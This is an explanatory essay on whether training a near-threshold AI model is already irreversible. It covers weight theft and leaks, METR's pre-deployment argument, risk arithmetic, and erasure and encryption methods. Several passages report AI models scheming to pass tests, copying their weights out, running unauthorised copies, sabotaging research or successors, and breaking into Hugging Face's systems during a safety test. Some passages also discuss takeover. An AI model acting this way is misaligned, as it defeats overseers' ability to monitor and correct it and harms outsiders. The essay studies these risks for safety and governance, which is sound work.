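# Whether training a near-threshold AI model is already the irreversible step

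## What does training produce, and when can a step not be undone?

The companies that build the most capable AI models, called frontier models, check them for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a biological weapon. They do most of this checking after training a model and before releasing it outside the company. Some researchers raise the too-late objection, that testing a finished model cannot prevent a hazard that begins once the model exists. They argue that, even before release, someone may steal a dangerous model, the company's own staff may misuse it, or the model itself may act harmfully.

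People who press the objection sometimes add that training, unlike release, is hard for a company to undo. Whether they are right depends on what a training run produces and what "undo" means.

### The file

A modern AI model is a neural network, made of many simple processing units joined by connections. Each connection has a strength, expressed as a number called a weight. The weights start out random. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network examples and adjusts the weights when the output is wrong. Nobody writes the model's abilities into it by hand, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research by an international panel of experts. The weights hold what the model has learned, and the file containing them, together with the software that reads it, is enough to run the model.

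Engineers measure a model's size in parameters, which are its weights plus other learned numbers called biases. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters makes a one-terabyte file. At two bytes, a common and more precise format, the file is two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized external hard drive. Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI, has about 1.05 trillion parameters, according to menow.fr's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Large 4*. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* described the weights of Anthropic's Claude models as a terabyte-sized file when the company still had only about 300 employees.

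Making the file costs far more than using it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, listed only two other things that someone with the file would need. One is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated at under half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). The other is the architecture, the plan of how the units connect, which RAND thought the holder might work out from the weights themselves. Many organisations could also obtain the hardware. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, every example in that model's documentation runs it on eight graphics processors, whereas a leading developer trains on tens or hundreds of thousands of such chips.

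### From the first checkpoint to release

Suppose a company plans to train a trillion-parameter model called Heron. The company's safety policy sets a capability threshold, which is a level of dangerous ability at which the company must strengthen its safeguards. For Heron, the threshold might be the ability to break into well-defended computer networks without human help. Before training starts, the company has chips, data and a plan, and if it drops the plan, Heron won't exist.

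The run starts with pretraining, in which the network learns patterns from a very large amount of text, images and other material over weeks or months. Machines break down during a computation that long, so engineers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Heron's first checkpoint, saved a day or two in, is a one-terabyte file containing a model that can barely finish a sentence. Only the company has it, though the file may be stored on another firm's machines, since some developers rent their chips from specialised providers. If the company stopped now, Heron would get no better. The checkpoint would still exist until somebody deleted it, but hardly anyone would have a reason to want it.

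By the end of pretraining, the company has a "base model" with broad knowledge, and probably some earlier checkpoints. It then shapes the base model for particular uses in a second stage called post-training. Much of this is reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model's good outputs, penalises its bad ones, and adjusts the weights to make the good ones more likely. The reward may depend on human preferences or on an automated check, such as whether code runs or a sum is correct.

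The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from this second stage, post-training, and from giving models more computing power when people use them, rather than from larger models alone. Heron could therefore be well short of the threshold as a base model and cross it during reinforcement learning. "The end of training" is also a loose expression, because developers go back and forth between post-training and testing, and many keep adjusting a model after customers have started using it.

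At some point in this stage Heron becomes a near-threshold model, meaning that it may reach a capability threshold, or may already have reached one, without anyone having established it. The term partly describes what people know, so Heron could be reclassified from near-threshold to over the threshold with no change to its weights, because somebody ran the right test. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that Google, Anthropic and OpenAI all reported in 2025 that their models were approaching critical risk thresholds. Companies can test checkpoints while the run continues, though whether such tests give warning early enough is a separate question.

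The company is still the only holder, but it now holds more copies and more versions of the model. For example, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic kept "helpful-only" snapshots of Claude Mythos Preview, which lack the usual safeguards, alongside the standard model during training. If Heron's makers stopped here, the model would stop improving, but the files would remain and would by now be worth stealing.

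Next the company's staff start to use Heron, perhaps to write code or to help with research on its successor. Delaney and colleagues estimate that this stage lasted roughly six months for OpenAI's GPT-4, though they think it has probably been shorter for newer models. Anthropic made an early version of Mythos Preview available to its staff on 24 February 2026 and announced the model to the public six weeks later, on 7 April.

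Researchers define internal deployment differently. Stix and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) rejects that definition because a model doing sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or maintaining core systems, raises most of the same concerns whether or not the public can also use it. It keeps a separate term, "unreleased models", for those that outsiders have never had access to, where the special difficulty is judging how much damage a thief could do with a model whose abilities are hard to assess. Both concerns are reasonable, but the too-late objection is about what happens before release, so internal use here means a company's use of its model before releasing it, or without ever releasing it.

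Employees can use Heron without holding a copy of it, because the weights stay on the company's servers. If the company ended internal use, staff could no longer use Heron, and Heron could no longer use the access they had given it. The company would still have the weights, and would have to repair any earlier damage separately.

The company can then release the model in several ways. Most often it offers the model as a service, and customers send requests over the internet and receive replies. The weights remain with the company, or with a cloud firm that runs the service for it, and the company can withdraw access in an afternoon. Customers never have a copy of Heron, but they keep the replies they have already received. This matters because developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's replies, which carries over some of its ability (a process called distillation). The company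 might also install Heron on a particular client's machines, and then that client does have a copy. RAND's researchers treated clients' machines as a separate environment in which weights need protecting, alongside training, research, internal deployment and the public service, as Fierce Network reported in *Model weights are the heart of AI's intelligence*.

Finally, the company could publish the weights for anyone to download. Mistral AI used two of these forms of release within a month. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview of Mistral Large 4 through its own service, and on 29 October it put the weights of an improved version on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. Until the 29th, Mistral could have ended outsiders' access by closing the preview. Now, even if it shut down its service, anyone who had downloaded the weights could keep running them on their own hardware. NTIA, a US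 government agency that advises on telecommunications policy, has pointed out that running open weights this way also limits anyone's ability to monitor how they are used.

At any stage after the first checkpoint, the company can stop what it is doing, but the file will remain. To get rid of it, the company has to find and delete every copy, which may be impossible once others hold copies.

### What "irreversible" can mean

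Environmental writers have argued about the word "irreversible" for longer than writers on AI have. Manson (2007) distinguished thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of it. Sunstein (2010), in *Irreversibility*, observed that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs one way. A training run is irreversible in that sense too, since the electricity and money are gone, but that is not what worries people. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, reviewed 91 scientific articles that made substantive use of the idea and found a definition in only about a quarter of them. They also found that researchers sometimes use the word to convey urgency. Calling training "the irreversible step" likewise conveys alarm, whether or not the speaker has defined the term.

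It can mean at least three things here.

If somebody burns the only copy of a handwritten letter, nothing can bring it back. Buhr and colleagues call this kind of irreversibility categorical, and extinction is one of their examples. Other cases depend on the timescale. The paper quotes a definition from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, which treats a state as irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. The loss of a glacier is irreversible on the timescale of a human life, though perhaps not over geological time.

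A hazard can outlast the act that created it. If somebody digs a deep pit beside a footpath and goes home, the danger remains until someone fills the pit, even if nobody ever falls in. Buhr and colleagues quote a definition with the same structure from Lenton, who works on climate tipping points. Under this definition, a change is reversible if the system recovers once the pressure that caused it drops back, and irreversible if recovery takes a larger push the other way. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) ranks training as less reversible than release in the same sense.

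A car sliding on ice towards a wall passes the point of no return when the distance left becomes shorter than the distance it needs to stop. Nothing has broken yet, but the driver can no longer prevent the crash. Daniel Kokotajlo uses this idea in *The date of AI Takeover* when he argues that the date to worry about is the day people lose the ability to reduce the risk significantly, which might come years before the takeover itself.

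Irreversibility and danger don't always occur together. Burning a letter can't be undone, but it endangers nobody. A pit is dangerous, but a person with a shovel can fill it in. Publishing the weights of a weak model is permanent because the copies can't be recalled, but no disaster follows.

Suppose that Heron has been through reinforcement learning, the company suspects that it has crossed the threshold, and the company halts all training, internal use and release. The company still has the weights, and a thief who got hold of them would have a model that may be able to break into well-defended networks. Training has therefore created a lasting hazard that halting does not remove. But if nobody else has a copy, the company can still delete its own. That would leave the world much as it was, except that the company has spent money and its engineers know how to make another Heron. Nor has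 anyone passed a point of no return. Before a disaster could happen, someone would have to copy the weights, find the chips to run the model, and use it for an attack that the defenders failed to stop, and people could intervene at each of these steps. They could also make the weights harder to copy. RAND suggested that developers might apply protective measures by default to potentially risky models that nobody has assessed yet.

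That scenario is hypothetical and rests on assumptions that may turn out false. Lenton adds to his definition that a change can be reversible in principle but not in practice. If companies cannot reliably find and destroy every copy of their own checkpoints, the hazard starts to look permanent. If theft is close to certain and a thief could do catastrophic damage before anyone noticed, then the day Heron crossed the threshold was effectively the point of no return. The same would be true if the model could copy itself out of the company's control during training.

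The alternatives also differ in how irreversible they are. Sunstein says one way to understand irreversibility is through the value of keeping options open while the future is uncertain. A company that has not trained Heron can still train it next year. A company that has trained Heron and guarded it well can probably still delete it, though it has run a risk in the meantime. A company that has published the weights can no longer delete every copy.

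## What is the argument that training is already the dangerous step?

In January 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, published a short post with a fairly complete version of the too-late objection. It wrote that the safety policies of companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind focused on testing models before public release, and that much of the work of outside testers, including its own, did the same.

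Makers of many other products also test them before release. They crash-test cars, check toys for choking hazards and run clinical trials on medicines. METR thinks this makes sense when the customer is the person mainly at risk, and that it would make sense for AI if most of the danger came from malicious users or mass adoption. But a company with a powerful model can endanger people who have never been its customers, just by having the model or using it in-house. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* (July 2026), former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler likened this risk to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight onto people who weren't passengers.

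METR describes three harms that can come before release. First, someone who wants to do damage may steal the weights, or steal the company's training methods and build a model with them. The methods exist before the weights do, so the risk of their theft predates any particular training run. Second, the company's own staff may misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons, which tests can't prevent if the company runs them only after employees have started using the model. Third, the model may pursue goals nobody meant it to have. It might sabotage research, copy its weights off the company's machines, or win human supporters by persuasion or threats, possibly during training.

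These harms can combine. Transformer points out that a malicious insider could use a well-behaved model to help pass that model's weights to a foreign government.

In a footnote, METR calls training "much less reversible" than public access or internal use, solely because of the risk of theft. Stopping either of those ends the risks that come from it, but somebody may still steal the weights after training stops. METR therefore says that even storing a powerful model's weights could be an unacceptable threat.

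The case for calling training irreversible depends on how serious the risk of theft is. A rogue employee or a misbehaving model can also do lasting damage, but the company can prevent further damage by switching the model off, provided no copy is running elsewhere.

METR recommends that companies secure their weights before developing more powerful models, forecast what the next model will be able to do, and not build one that their safeguards can't handle. At the very least, it says, they should test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use. It compares these measures to the precautions that governments require of people who study dangerous pathogens or develop nuclear technology, which start long before anyone uses the results. METR still supports testing before release. It says in a footnote that such tests can prevent many harms, such as customers using a model for cybercrime,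 and are probably necessary but not enough.

### The premises

METR doesn't lay its case out as a formal argument. Written as one, it goes roughly like this:

1. Once a model's weights exist, somebody can copy them.
2. Nobody can recall a copy that has got away.
3. Somebody who holds a copy of a dangerous model could do grave harm with it.
4. Tests of the finished model take place after the weights exist.
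5. Therefore the company must secure the weights before it trains the model.

If the four premises are true, testing a finished model cannot prevent a theft that happens before the testing is over. Suppose a thief copies Heron's weights in March, and testers discover in April that Heron can break into well-defended networks. The discovery may help people prepare, but the thief still has the weights. This would be true even if the tests were perfect, and I can't see a good reply to this argument.

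The conclusion about what a company must do doesn't follow from premises that are only about what can happen. Somebody could copy a hospital's patient records too, and how much the hospital should spend on preventing it depends on how likely and how bad the theft would be. The argument therefore needs another premise, that the risk is big enough to justify the cost of securing the weights early.

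The premises also support a later deadline than "before it trains the model." The security only has to be in place by the time the weights become dangerous, since stealing Heron's nearly useless first checkpoint would endanger nobody. Starting sooner still makes sense in practice, because nobody knows in advance which checkpoint will be the first dangerous one, and a company that finds out halfway through a run may not be able to rebuild its security in time.

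It is a bigger leap to conclude that training is the irreversible step because it creates weights that someone could steal. The irreversible event is a copy leaving the company, and until then the company can still delete the weights. METR doesn't draw this conclusion. It uses the phrase "less reversible" and says that possessing the weights imposes risks "absent strong security measures".

Deletion is a weaker answer in practice than in theory, however. A company may not know whether a copy has left its control, in which case it can't know whether deleting its own copies would end the risk. It will also be reluctant to delete such an expensive model, especially a good one. The risk will probably last as long as someone at the company finds the model useful, and perhaps longer if everyone forgets an archived copy.

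The premise about the timing of tests partly reflects how companies have chosen to work. They can test checkpoints during the run and let outsiders do the same. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside organisations, including METR, whose first assessments cover models during training and internal use, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He was pleased, but thought the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Still, a checkpoint can be tested only after it exists. More frequent testing shortens the time a company unknowingly holds a dangerous file, but only a forecast made before the run could remove that time.

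Testing only at the end of training may also miss evidence of danger. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers didn't intend. Its paper *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that a scheming model will pass the final tests if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and if people can't make sense of its reasoning. Warning signs might have been visible earlier in the run, before further training hid them. Apollo says it is very uncertain about this but considers it likely. If Apollo is right, testers who see only the finished model arrive too late and have also missed their best evidence.

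### Putting numbers on the risk

Whether the risk of theft justifies early security depends on four quantities:

expected harm = chance that the model is dangerous × chance that someone takes a copy × chance that the taker can use it × size of the harm

Each chance has to be estimated as if the earlier events have already happened. The second is the chance that someone steals a copy of a dangerous model, which is probably higher than for an ordinary model because more people want it. The third is the chance that whoever stole it can use it. A government agency able to get past good security probably also has the chips to use the model, so the figure for an average thief would be too low.

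If any of the four factors is close to zero, so is their product. A sceptic could accept most of the objection and still think the expected harm is small, for example because the security is good or because thieves couldn't do much with the file.

Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance each year that someone steals Heron's weights. The chance that they stay safe for *t* years is 0.98^*t*, so the chance of a theft within *t* years is 1 − 0.98^*t*. That is about 0.3% for two months and about 9.6% for five years.

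Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that Heron is dangerous, there is a 50% chance that the thief could use it, and the harm would be $10 billion. The table compares a few cases.

| How long the company keeps the weights | Yearly chance of theft | Chance of theft over the whole period | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two months | 2% | 0.3% | $8 million |
| Five years | 2% | 9.6% | $240 million |
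| Five years | 0.2% | 1.0% | $25 million |
| Two months | 50% | 10.9% | $270 million |

With these numbers, a company that deletes the weights after two months runs less risk than one that keeps them for five years with security ten times as good. People who call training the dangerous step tend to leave out how long the company keeps the weights afterwards, which here changes the risk almost thirtyfold. But if theft is very likely, as in the bottom row, even two months is too long.

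The example can also show the added risk of testing first and securing the weights later. Suppose the company tests Heron for two months with a 2% yearly chance of theft, then improves its security so that the yearly chance falls to 0.2%, and keeps the weights for five years in total. The overall chance of theft is about 1.3%, compared with 1.0% with the better security from the start. The delay adds about $7.5 million to the expected harm. Many companies would take that risk, especially since others would bear most of the loss. If the harm were $10 trillion instead of $10 billion, the same delay would add $7.5 billion and would look reckless.

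The 2% figure keeps the arithmetic easy, and evidence on actual thefts may support a very different one. The calculation also treats every month as equally risky. If a spy is already inside the company's network when training starts, most of the risk comes in the first few weeks, and deleting the file after two months reduces the risk much less than the table shows.

The formula covers only theft. For misuse by staff, the second factor becomes the chance that an employee tries to misuse the model, and the risk doesn't build up while the file is in storage and nobody is running it. A model that acts harmfully by itself could cause harm without anyone taking it.

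### Which step people think matters most

Some proposals put the main check at release. In its recommendations on the US Senate's AI roadmap, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted developers of highly capable systems to have to prove them suitable for release, and independent auditors to have the power to prohibit it. The institute may still think training is dangerous, but there is a good case for treating release as the decisive step. Release takes a model from a limited number of employees, whom the company has vetted and can watch, to perhaps millions of customers, some of whom will want to do harm. If the company publishes the weights, someone is certain to take a copy. Release is probably the step that matters for a model that is dangerous mainly because of what malicious customers might do with it, provided thieves can't get into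 the servers that hold it.

METR argues that training is the dangerous step unless the company secures the weights first. It disagrees with the release view mostly on the factual question of how good the security is. A company that could show that nobody could steal its weights would answer most of METR's argument about storage, but not its arguments about employees or the model itself.

Marius Hobbhahn, the chief executive of Apollo Research, said that a smart misaligned model (one whose goals differ from those its developers intended) would already cause harm during training or internal tests. "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm," he wrote on X in July 2026, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. He wrote this the week after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during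 a safety test.

Keeping outsiders out does little about this, because the threat is already inside the company. Hobbhahn (2026), in *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate*, calls scheming "a new kind of insider threat". Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the examples of a model that starts running unauthorised copies of itself within the company and one that tries to corrupt its successor. It adds that tests of the final checkpoint couldn't have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that earlier tests, tighter isolation and monitoring all help, but it is hard to build a secure box for something much smarter than you.

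The Hugging Face incident is good evidence that a model can hurt outsiders before it is released, but weaker evidence that training is the irreversible step. A break-in at another company is a serious harm, but people can investigate it and change their safeguards afterwards. Hobbhahn's claim applies to irreversible disaster only if the model is so capable that nobody has the chance to respond this way.

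Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect this. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) argues against building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the book's online supplement, divides AI development into the time before an AI could kill everyone if it preferred to, and the time after. Developers have to give the AI the right goals while they can still safely run tests, and those goals must then hold up in conditions that no test has covered.

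They illustrate this with a co-worker, Bob, whom you are thinking of making dictator of your country. If you tried him out as mock dictator of your town, the townspeople could still beat him up and take the job away, so you would learn little from his good behaviour there about what he'd do with an army. They also don't think developers can solve the problem by making a weak AI believe it has a chance to take over. An AI that falls for fake weapons is less intelligent than one that builds real weapons and understands them, and a training method that works on the first may fail on the second.

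Yudkowsky and Soares tie the danger to an AI's level of ability, presumably regardless of whether it gets there during training, during internal use or by designing a successor. But for a company about to start a training run, their position is stricter than anything METR recommends. Better security wouldn't make the run acceptable to them, and neither would testing every checkpoint, because the tests would all come before the conditions that matter. They conclude that researchers should not rush to push AI as far as it will go.

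Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who works on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), rejects the sharp division. In Barak (2025), *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, he argues that abilities have grown quickly but continuously, and that different skills will pass the human level at different times. He expects each generation of models to do more in the real world than the last, and to fail in ways that people can see and learn from. On this view there are many Bobs, who get an intern's job, then a manager's, then perhaps a town to run. For a disaster to come without warning, all of them would have to hide their intentions perfectly while still making mistakes in everything else. Barak doesn't believe that a working alignment method will fail completely after one more sixteen-hour training run.

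A commenter on Barak's post replied that moving gradually from failures you can observe to failures that kill the observer doesn't remove the need to generalise from one to the other. Another worried that models might be able to hide their scheming reliably at a level of ability far below the one needed for takeover. Researchers could then study only the clumsy schemers, and would have to hope that the lessons applied to the rest. Barak answers that a tendency to act covertly would probably grow gradually from one generation to the next, and that people would notice it well before superintelligence. He concedes that people might have many chances to respond but miss them all by explaining away the failures they see.

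This disagreement mostly concerns what a model might do by itself. Gradual progress is less reassuring about theft, because a thief either has the file or doesn't. But a single theft matters less if Heron is only slightly more capable than models anyone can download, because the thief gains little beyond what he could have downloaded and defenders have had time to prepare for most of what he could do.

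If risk rises by degrees, it makes sense to test a model repeatedly instead of once. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an approach that would test a model whenever its risk is likely to have risen enough to matter, for instance when it beats the previous best on general benchmarks, whether during training or after release. The model would be tested again after a big change, such as connecting it to web search or letting users fine-tune it. It would also be tested after advances made elsewhere, since other people's research may let users get new abilities out of a model that its developer hasn't changed.

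## Can copied model weights be recalled or reliably destroyed?

METR's argument depends on a copy of the weights being impossible to recall once it is outside the developer's control. Weights, like any other computer file, are hard to recall because copying them leaves the original intact, and the only trace may be a log entry that nobody reads.

Copying is also quick. In March 2023 a server in Chicago downloaded all four sizes of Meta's language model LLaMA, 235 gigabytes in total, in 98 minutes. At that speed, Heron's one-terabyte file would take about seven hours.

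### Two leaks

Meta released LLaMA in February 2023, but only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the model spread from there by torrent, CyberScoop reported. People who download a torrent can pass pieces of the file to others without a central server, so Meta couldn't stop the spread by shutting down one computer.

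On 20 March, Meta (2023) made a copyright request asking GitHub, a code-sharing website, to remove llama-dl, a project containing a short script for downloading the weights. GitHub applied the request to all 403 copies of the project on its site. The head of Hugging Face also warned users not to upload the weights, according to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

Copyright is a weak tool for recalling copied weights. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, if a user contests a removal, the site restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner sues. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights. Somebody posted a draft objection to Meta's takedown notice on GitHub, arguing that copyright doesn't cover a network trained on public data. The draft still has blanks for the sender's name, so it isn't evidence that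 anyone filed it.

In June 2023, US senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley (2023) wrote to Meta asking what it had done to contain its leaked Llama model and track where it went. They also suggested that Meta should have anticipated the leak. Meta later published the weights of newer Llama models for anyone to download, so it soon had little reason to keep pursuing copies of the old ones.

The original LLaMA models are still easy to find. Hugging Face's *llama 7B* page offers the smallest one, intended for people who have permission to use it but have lost their copy. In June 2026 Hugging Face counted 189,033 downloads of it in the previous month, though many of those were probably automated.

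The second leak began around 28 January 2024, when a user called "Miqu Dev" put files on Hugging Face under the name miqu-1-70b. A link appeared on 4chan the same day. People who tried the model found it surprisingly good. In one benchmark it beat every language model except GPT-4, according to The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse*. Arthur Mensch, the chief executive of Mistral AI, then confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of one of its early customers had leaked an old Mistral model, as VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model* reported.

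Mensch proposed an edit to the leaker's page saying that the poster "might consider attribution", but didn't demand that anyone take the files down. The page's history on Hugging Face includes the edit. The files were still there in April 2025, and the page still had instructions for running the model in May 2026.

By then there were also other versions. The leaker had posted "quantised" files, which store each weight less precisely so that the model fits on a smaller machine. Another user converted them back to a more precise format. A third stacked overlapping blocks of that version's layers to make a larger model, *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, which was still available on Hugging Face in August 2026, with 28 downloads in the previous month. These later files don't match the leaked ones byte for byte, so even a search of the whole internet for exact duplicates would miss them.

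Mensch said the leaked version was watermarked, meaning it carried a hidden identifying signal. Such a signal doesn't stop a copy from running. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) explains that it can help a developer trace a modified model back to its source, but is harder to maintain once outsiders hold the weights.

Neither leak is a very good test of whether a determined company could get its weights back, because Meta and Mistral both had limited reason to try. Microsoft's withdrawal of WizardLM 2 is a better test. In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the model's weights, then withdrew them a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for offensive output. By then, several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it elsewhere. In *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, 404 Media concluded that nobody could effectively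 remove it from the internet.

Takedowns still deter people who won't search very hard. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that motivated people can still get a model if someone has saved a copy or posted it on another site, and people who would use Heron to attack a network are presumably motivated.

All three models spread in public. A spy who stole Heron would probably keep the file private, so there might be only two or three copies to find. The police could in principle seize them, but the company would first have to learn of the theft and identify the thief. Even a successful raid wouldn't show that the thief had no other copy.

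### Deleting a copy and proving it

Deleting the company's own copies of Heron is the easiest part. The company has to find all the checkpoints, backups and quantised versions, including any on rented servers or researchers' machines. Ordinary deletion usually removes only a file's entry in the drive's index, and the data stay until something overwrites them, so the company may need to overwrite or shred the drives. This is tedious but feasible if the company kept good records from the start.

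Outsiders might want proof that a model has been destroyed, for instance if a treaty obliged a country to destroy it. Computer scientists have studied a narrower problem called proof of secure erasure, in which an inspector wants evidence that a device has wiped its memory. In most versions, as *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) describes, the inspector makes the device fill its memory with meaningless data. Under the paper's definition, the data must be as large as all the memory the device can write to, and the device's memory must be identical to the data at some moment during the test.

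Suppose a machine has ten terabytes of storage and Heron's weights take up one. The inspector sends ten terabytes of random numbers and asks for them back. Nobody can compress random numbers, so the machine needs all its storage to hold them and has to overwrite the weights. If it returns the numbers correctly, Heron is no longer on that machine.

This fails if the machine secretly has eleven terabytes, or if it can send the random numbers to a second computer, keep Heron, and fetch the numbers back when the inspector asks. Most software-based methods therefore assume that the device can't communicate with anything else during the test. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) presents three protocols that assume only that communication with an outside device is relatively slow, so an answer fetched from elsewhere would arrive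 late.

Even a perfect proof covers only the tested machine at the time of the test. The company could copy Heron to a drive in another building on Monday, pass the inspection on Tuesday and copy it back on Wednesday.

Large clusters pose a further problem because even a small unwiped fraction of their memory could hold a model's weights. *Memory Wipes*, a blog post by samdorey, applies the random-number method to a whole computing cluster and aims to finish in minutes instead of hours or days. According to the post, a small amount of memory may be impossible to wipe. A cluster of 50,000 chips with 200 gigabytes of memory each has ten million gigabytes in total. If the wipe missed one ten-thousandth of that, the remaining 1,000 gigabytes could hold all of Heron.

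The inspector also needs to know about every machine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls this checking completeness: establishing that there are no undeclared large computing clusters and no undeclared large-scale uses of declared ones. A single drive holding copied weights is much harder to find than a cluster.

One way round this is to keep a record of the data entering and leaving the data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes putting a device on every data connection in or out. The devices would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data change. An auditor could later demand the original data, check that they match the code, and have a secure facility examine them. If this worked, the company couldn't secretly send Heron out over those connections, and a later proof of erasure would be much more convincing. It wouldn't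 catch an employee who walked out with a drive, and the devices would have to be in place before the weights existed.

None of these methods works against a thief, who won't volunteer for an inspection. A cryptographic technique called certified deletion might seem to help, since it lets the holder of encrypted data prove that he has given up any chance of reading them. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, compare the problem to a locked safe. If Alice gives Bob the safe without the combination and he later returns it unopened, she knows he can't read what is inside, even if he learns the combination afterwards. If she gives him an encrypted file instead, returning it proves nothing, because he may have kept a copy.

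Certified deletion can be achieved by encoding a message in quantum states, such as the states of single particles of light. Nobody can, in general, copy an unknown quantum state, and measuring one disturbs it. To prove deletion, the recipient has to make a measurement that prevents them from ever decrypting the message. *Composably secure device-independent encryption with certified deletion* (2020) explains why this can't work with ordinary data. The recipient could have copied the data, so a certificate can show only that they deleted one copy.

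Model weights are ordinary data. A company might one day be able to send a customer Heron in quantum form to prevent copying, but the customer would have to convert it back into ordinary data to run it on conventional chips, and could copy it then. Quantum form also wouldn't stop a thief from copying the file on the company's servers.

### Can a copy be made useless?

A company could try to make copies of Heron's weights unusable instead of tracking them down. If it encrypts the weights, anyone who takes the file without the key has a terabyte of unreadable data. The key can be as short as 32 bytes, and if the company destroys it, every encrypted copy becomes useless at once, including stolen copies and ones the company has forgotten about.

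Destroying the encryption key is the best answer to the claim that nobody can undo a leak, but it works only if nobody has copied the unencrypted weights or the key, which is a much smaller file than the weights. Special hardware can store a key without releasing it. But a company that loses its only key loses the model, so it will want a backup, and would then have to be sure of destroying the backup too.

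Weights are harder to protect while the model is running. In practice chips work on decrypted numbers, so whoever controls the machine might read the weights from its memory. Confidential computing tries to prevent this by having the processor decrypt data only inside a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, which even the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. Through remote attestation, the hardware can also send an outsider a signed report of which code it has loaded there.

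Sources disagree about how well this works for large models. *Towards Verifiable Federated Unlearning* (2025) finds that most current environments have too little memory to store and process large models. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, from MIRI, a research institute that works on the dangers of advanced AI, is more optimistic. It associates the tight memory limits with early designs such as Intel's SGX and points to newer systems that protect an entire virtual computer. A talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, calls the present technologies a patchwork and proposes extending them to a whole data centre, with tamper-evident cameras and controls on who can enter.

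The *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* (2024) goes further and proposes building rules into the chips, one of which would let weights leave only in encrypted form. According to the report, this would first require solving several technical problems. So a company can already encrypt its stored weights and protect some of the machines that use them, but protecting weights through weeks of training on tens of thousands of chips still seems to be mostly a plan.

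Key destruction also requires the company to encrypt the weights early. If Heron spends a month on ordinary machines before the company encrypts it, a thief who copied the file during that month still has a usable copy. Destroying the keys could make training reversible in a fairly strong sense, but only for a company that has first secured the weights, as METR recommends.

Another idea, called unlearning, is to remove a model's dangerous knowledge and keep the rest. This usually means adjusting the weights until the model can no longer answer questions on a particular subject. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists unlearning as something a treaty might require. The paper describes current techniques as insufficient and estimates that better ones are one to five years away. It also warns that unlearning may be impossible for advanced models, because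 dangerous and useful knowledge may be too entangled to separate.

Better unlearning techniques still wouldn't recall copied weights, because unlearning produces a new file and leaves copies of the old one unchanged. *ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a way to prove, without revealing the altered model's weights, that a device's later answers come from that model, but it doesn't cover physically deleting the earlier weights. Unlearning may still help indirectly, because a company that can keep a safer version of Heron gives up less when it deletes the dangerous one.

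Permanent copies may not matter for long, because better models soon overtake them. LLaMA alarmed two senators in 2023, and hardly anyone worries about it now. Copies of Heron might be of as little concern in 2030 if defences improve faster than people find new uses for an old model. But a thief may need only a few weeks to do serious damage.

### Why companies keep old weights

A company that could destroy every copy of a model may not want to. On 4 November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It said it didn't want to be "irreversibly closing any doors". Deletion is irreversible too, so Sunstein's point about keeping options open also counts against it. A company that keeps an old model can still study it or bring it back.

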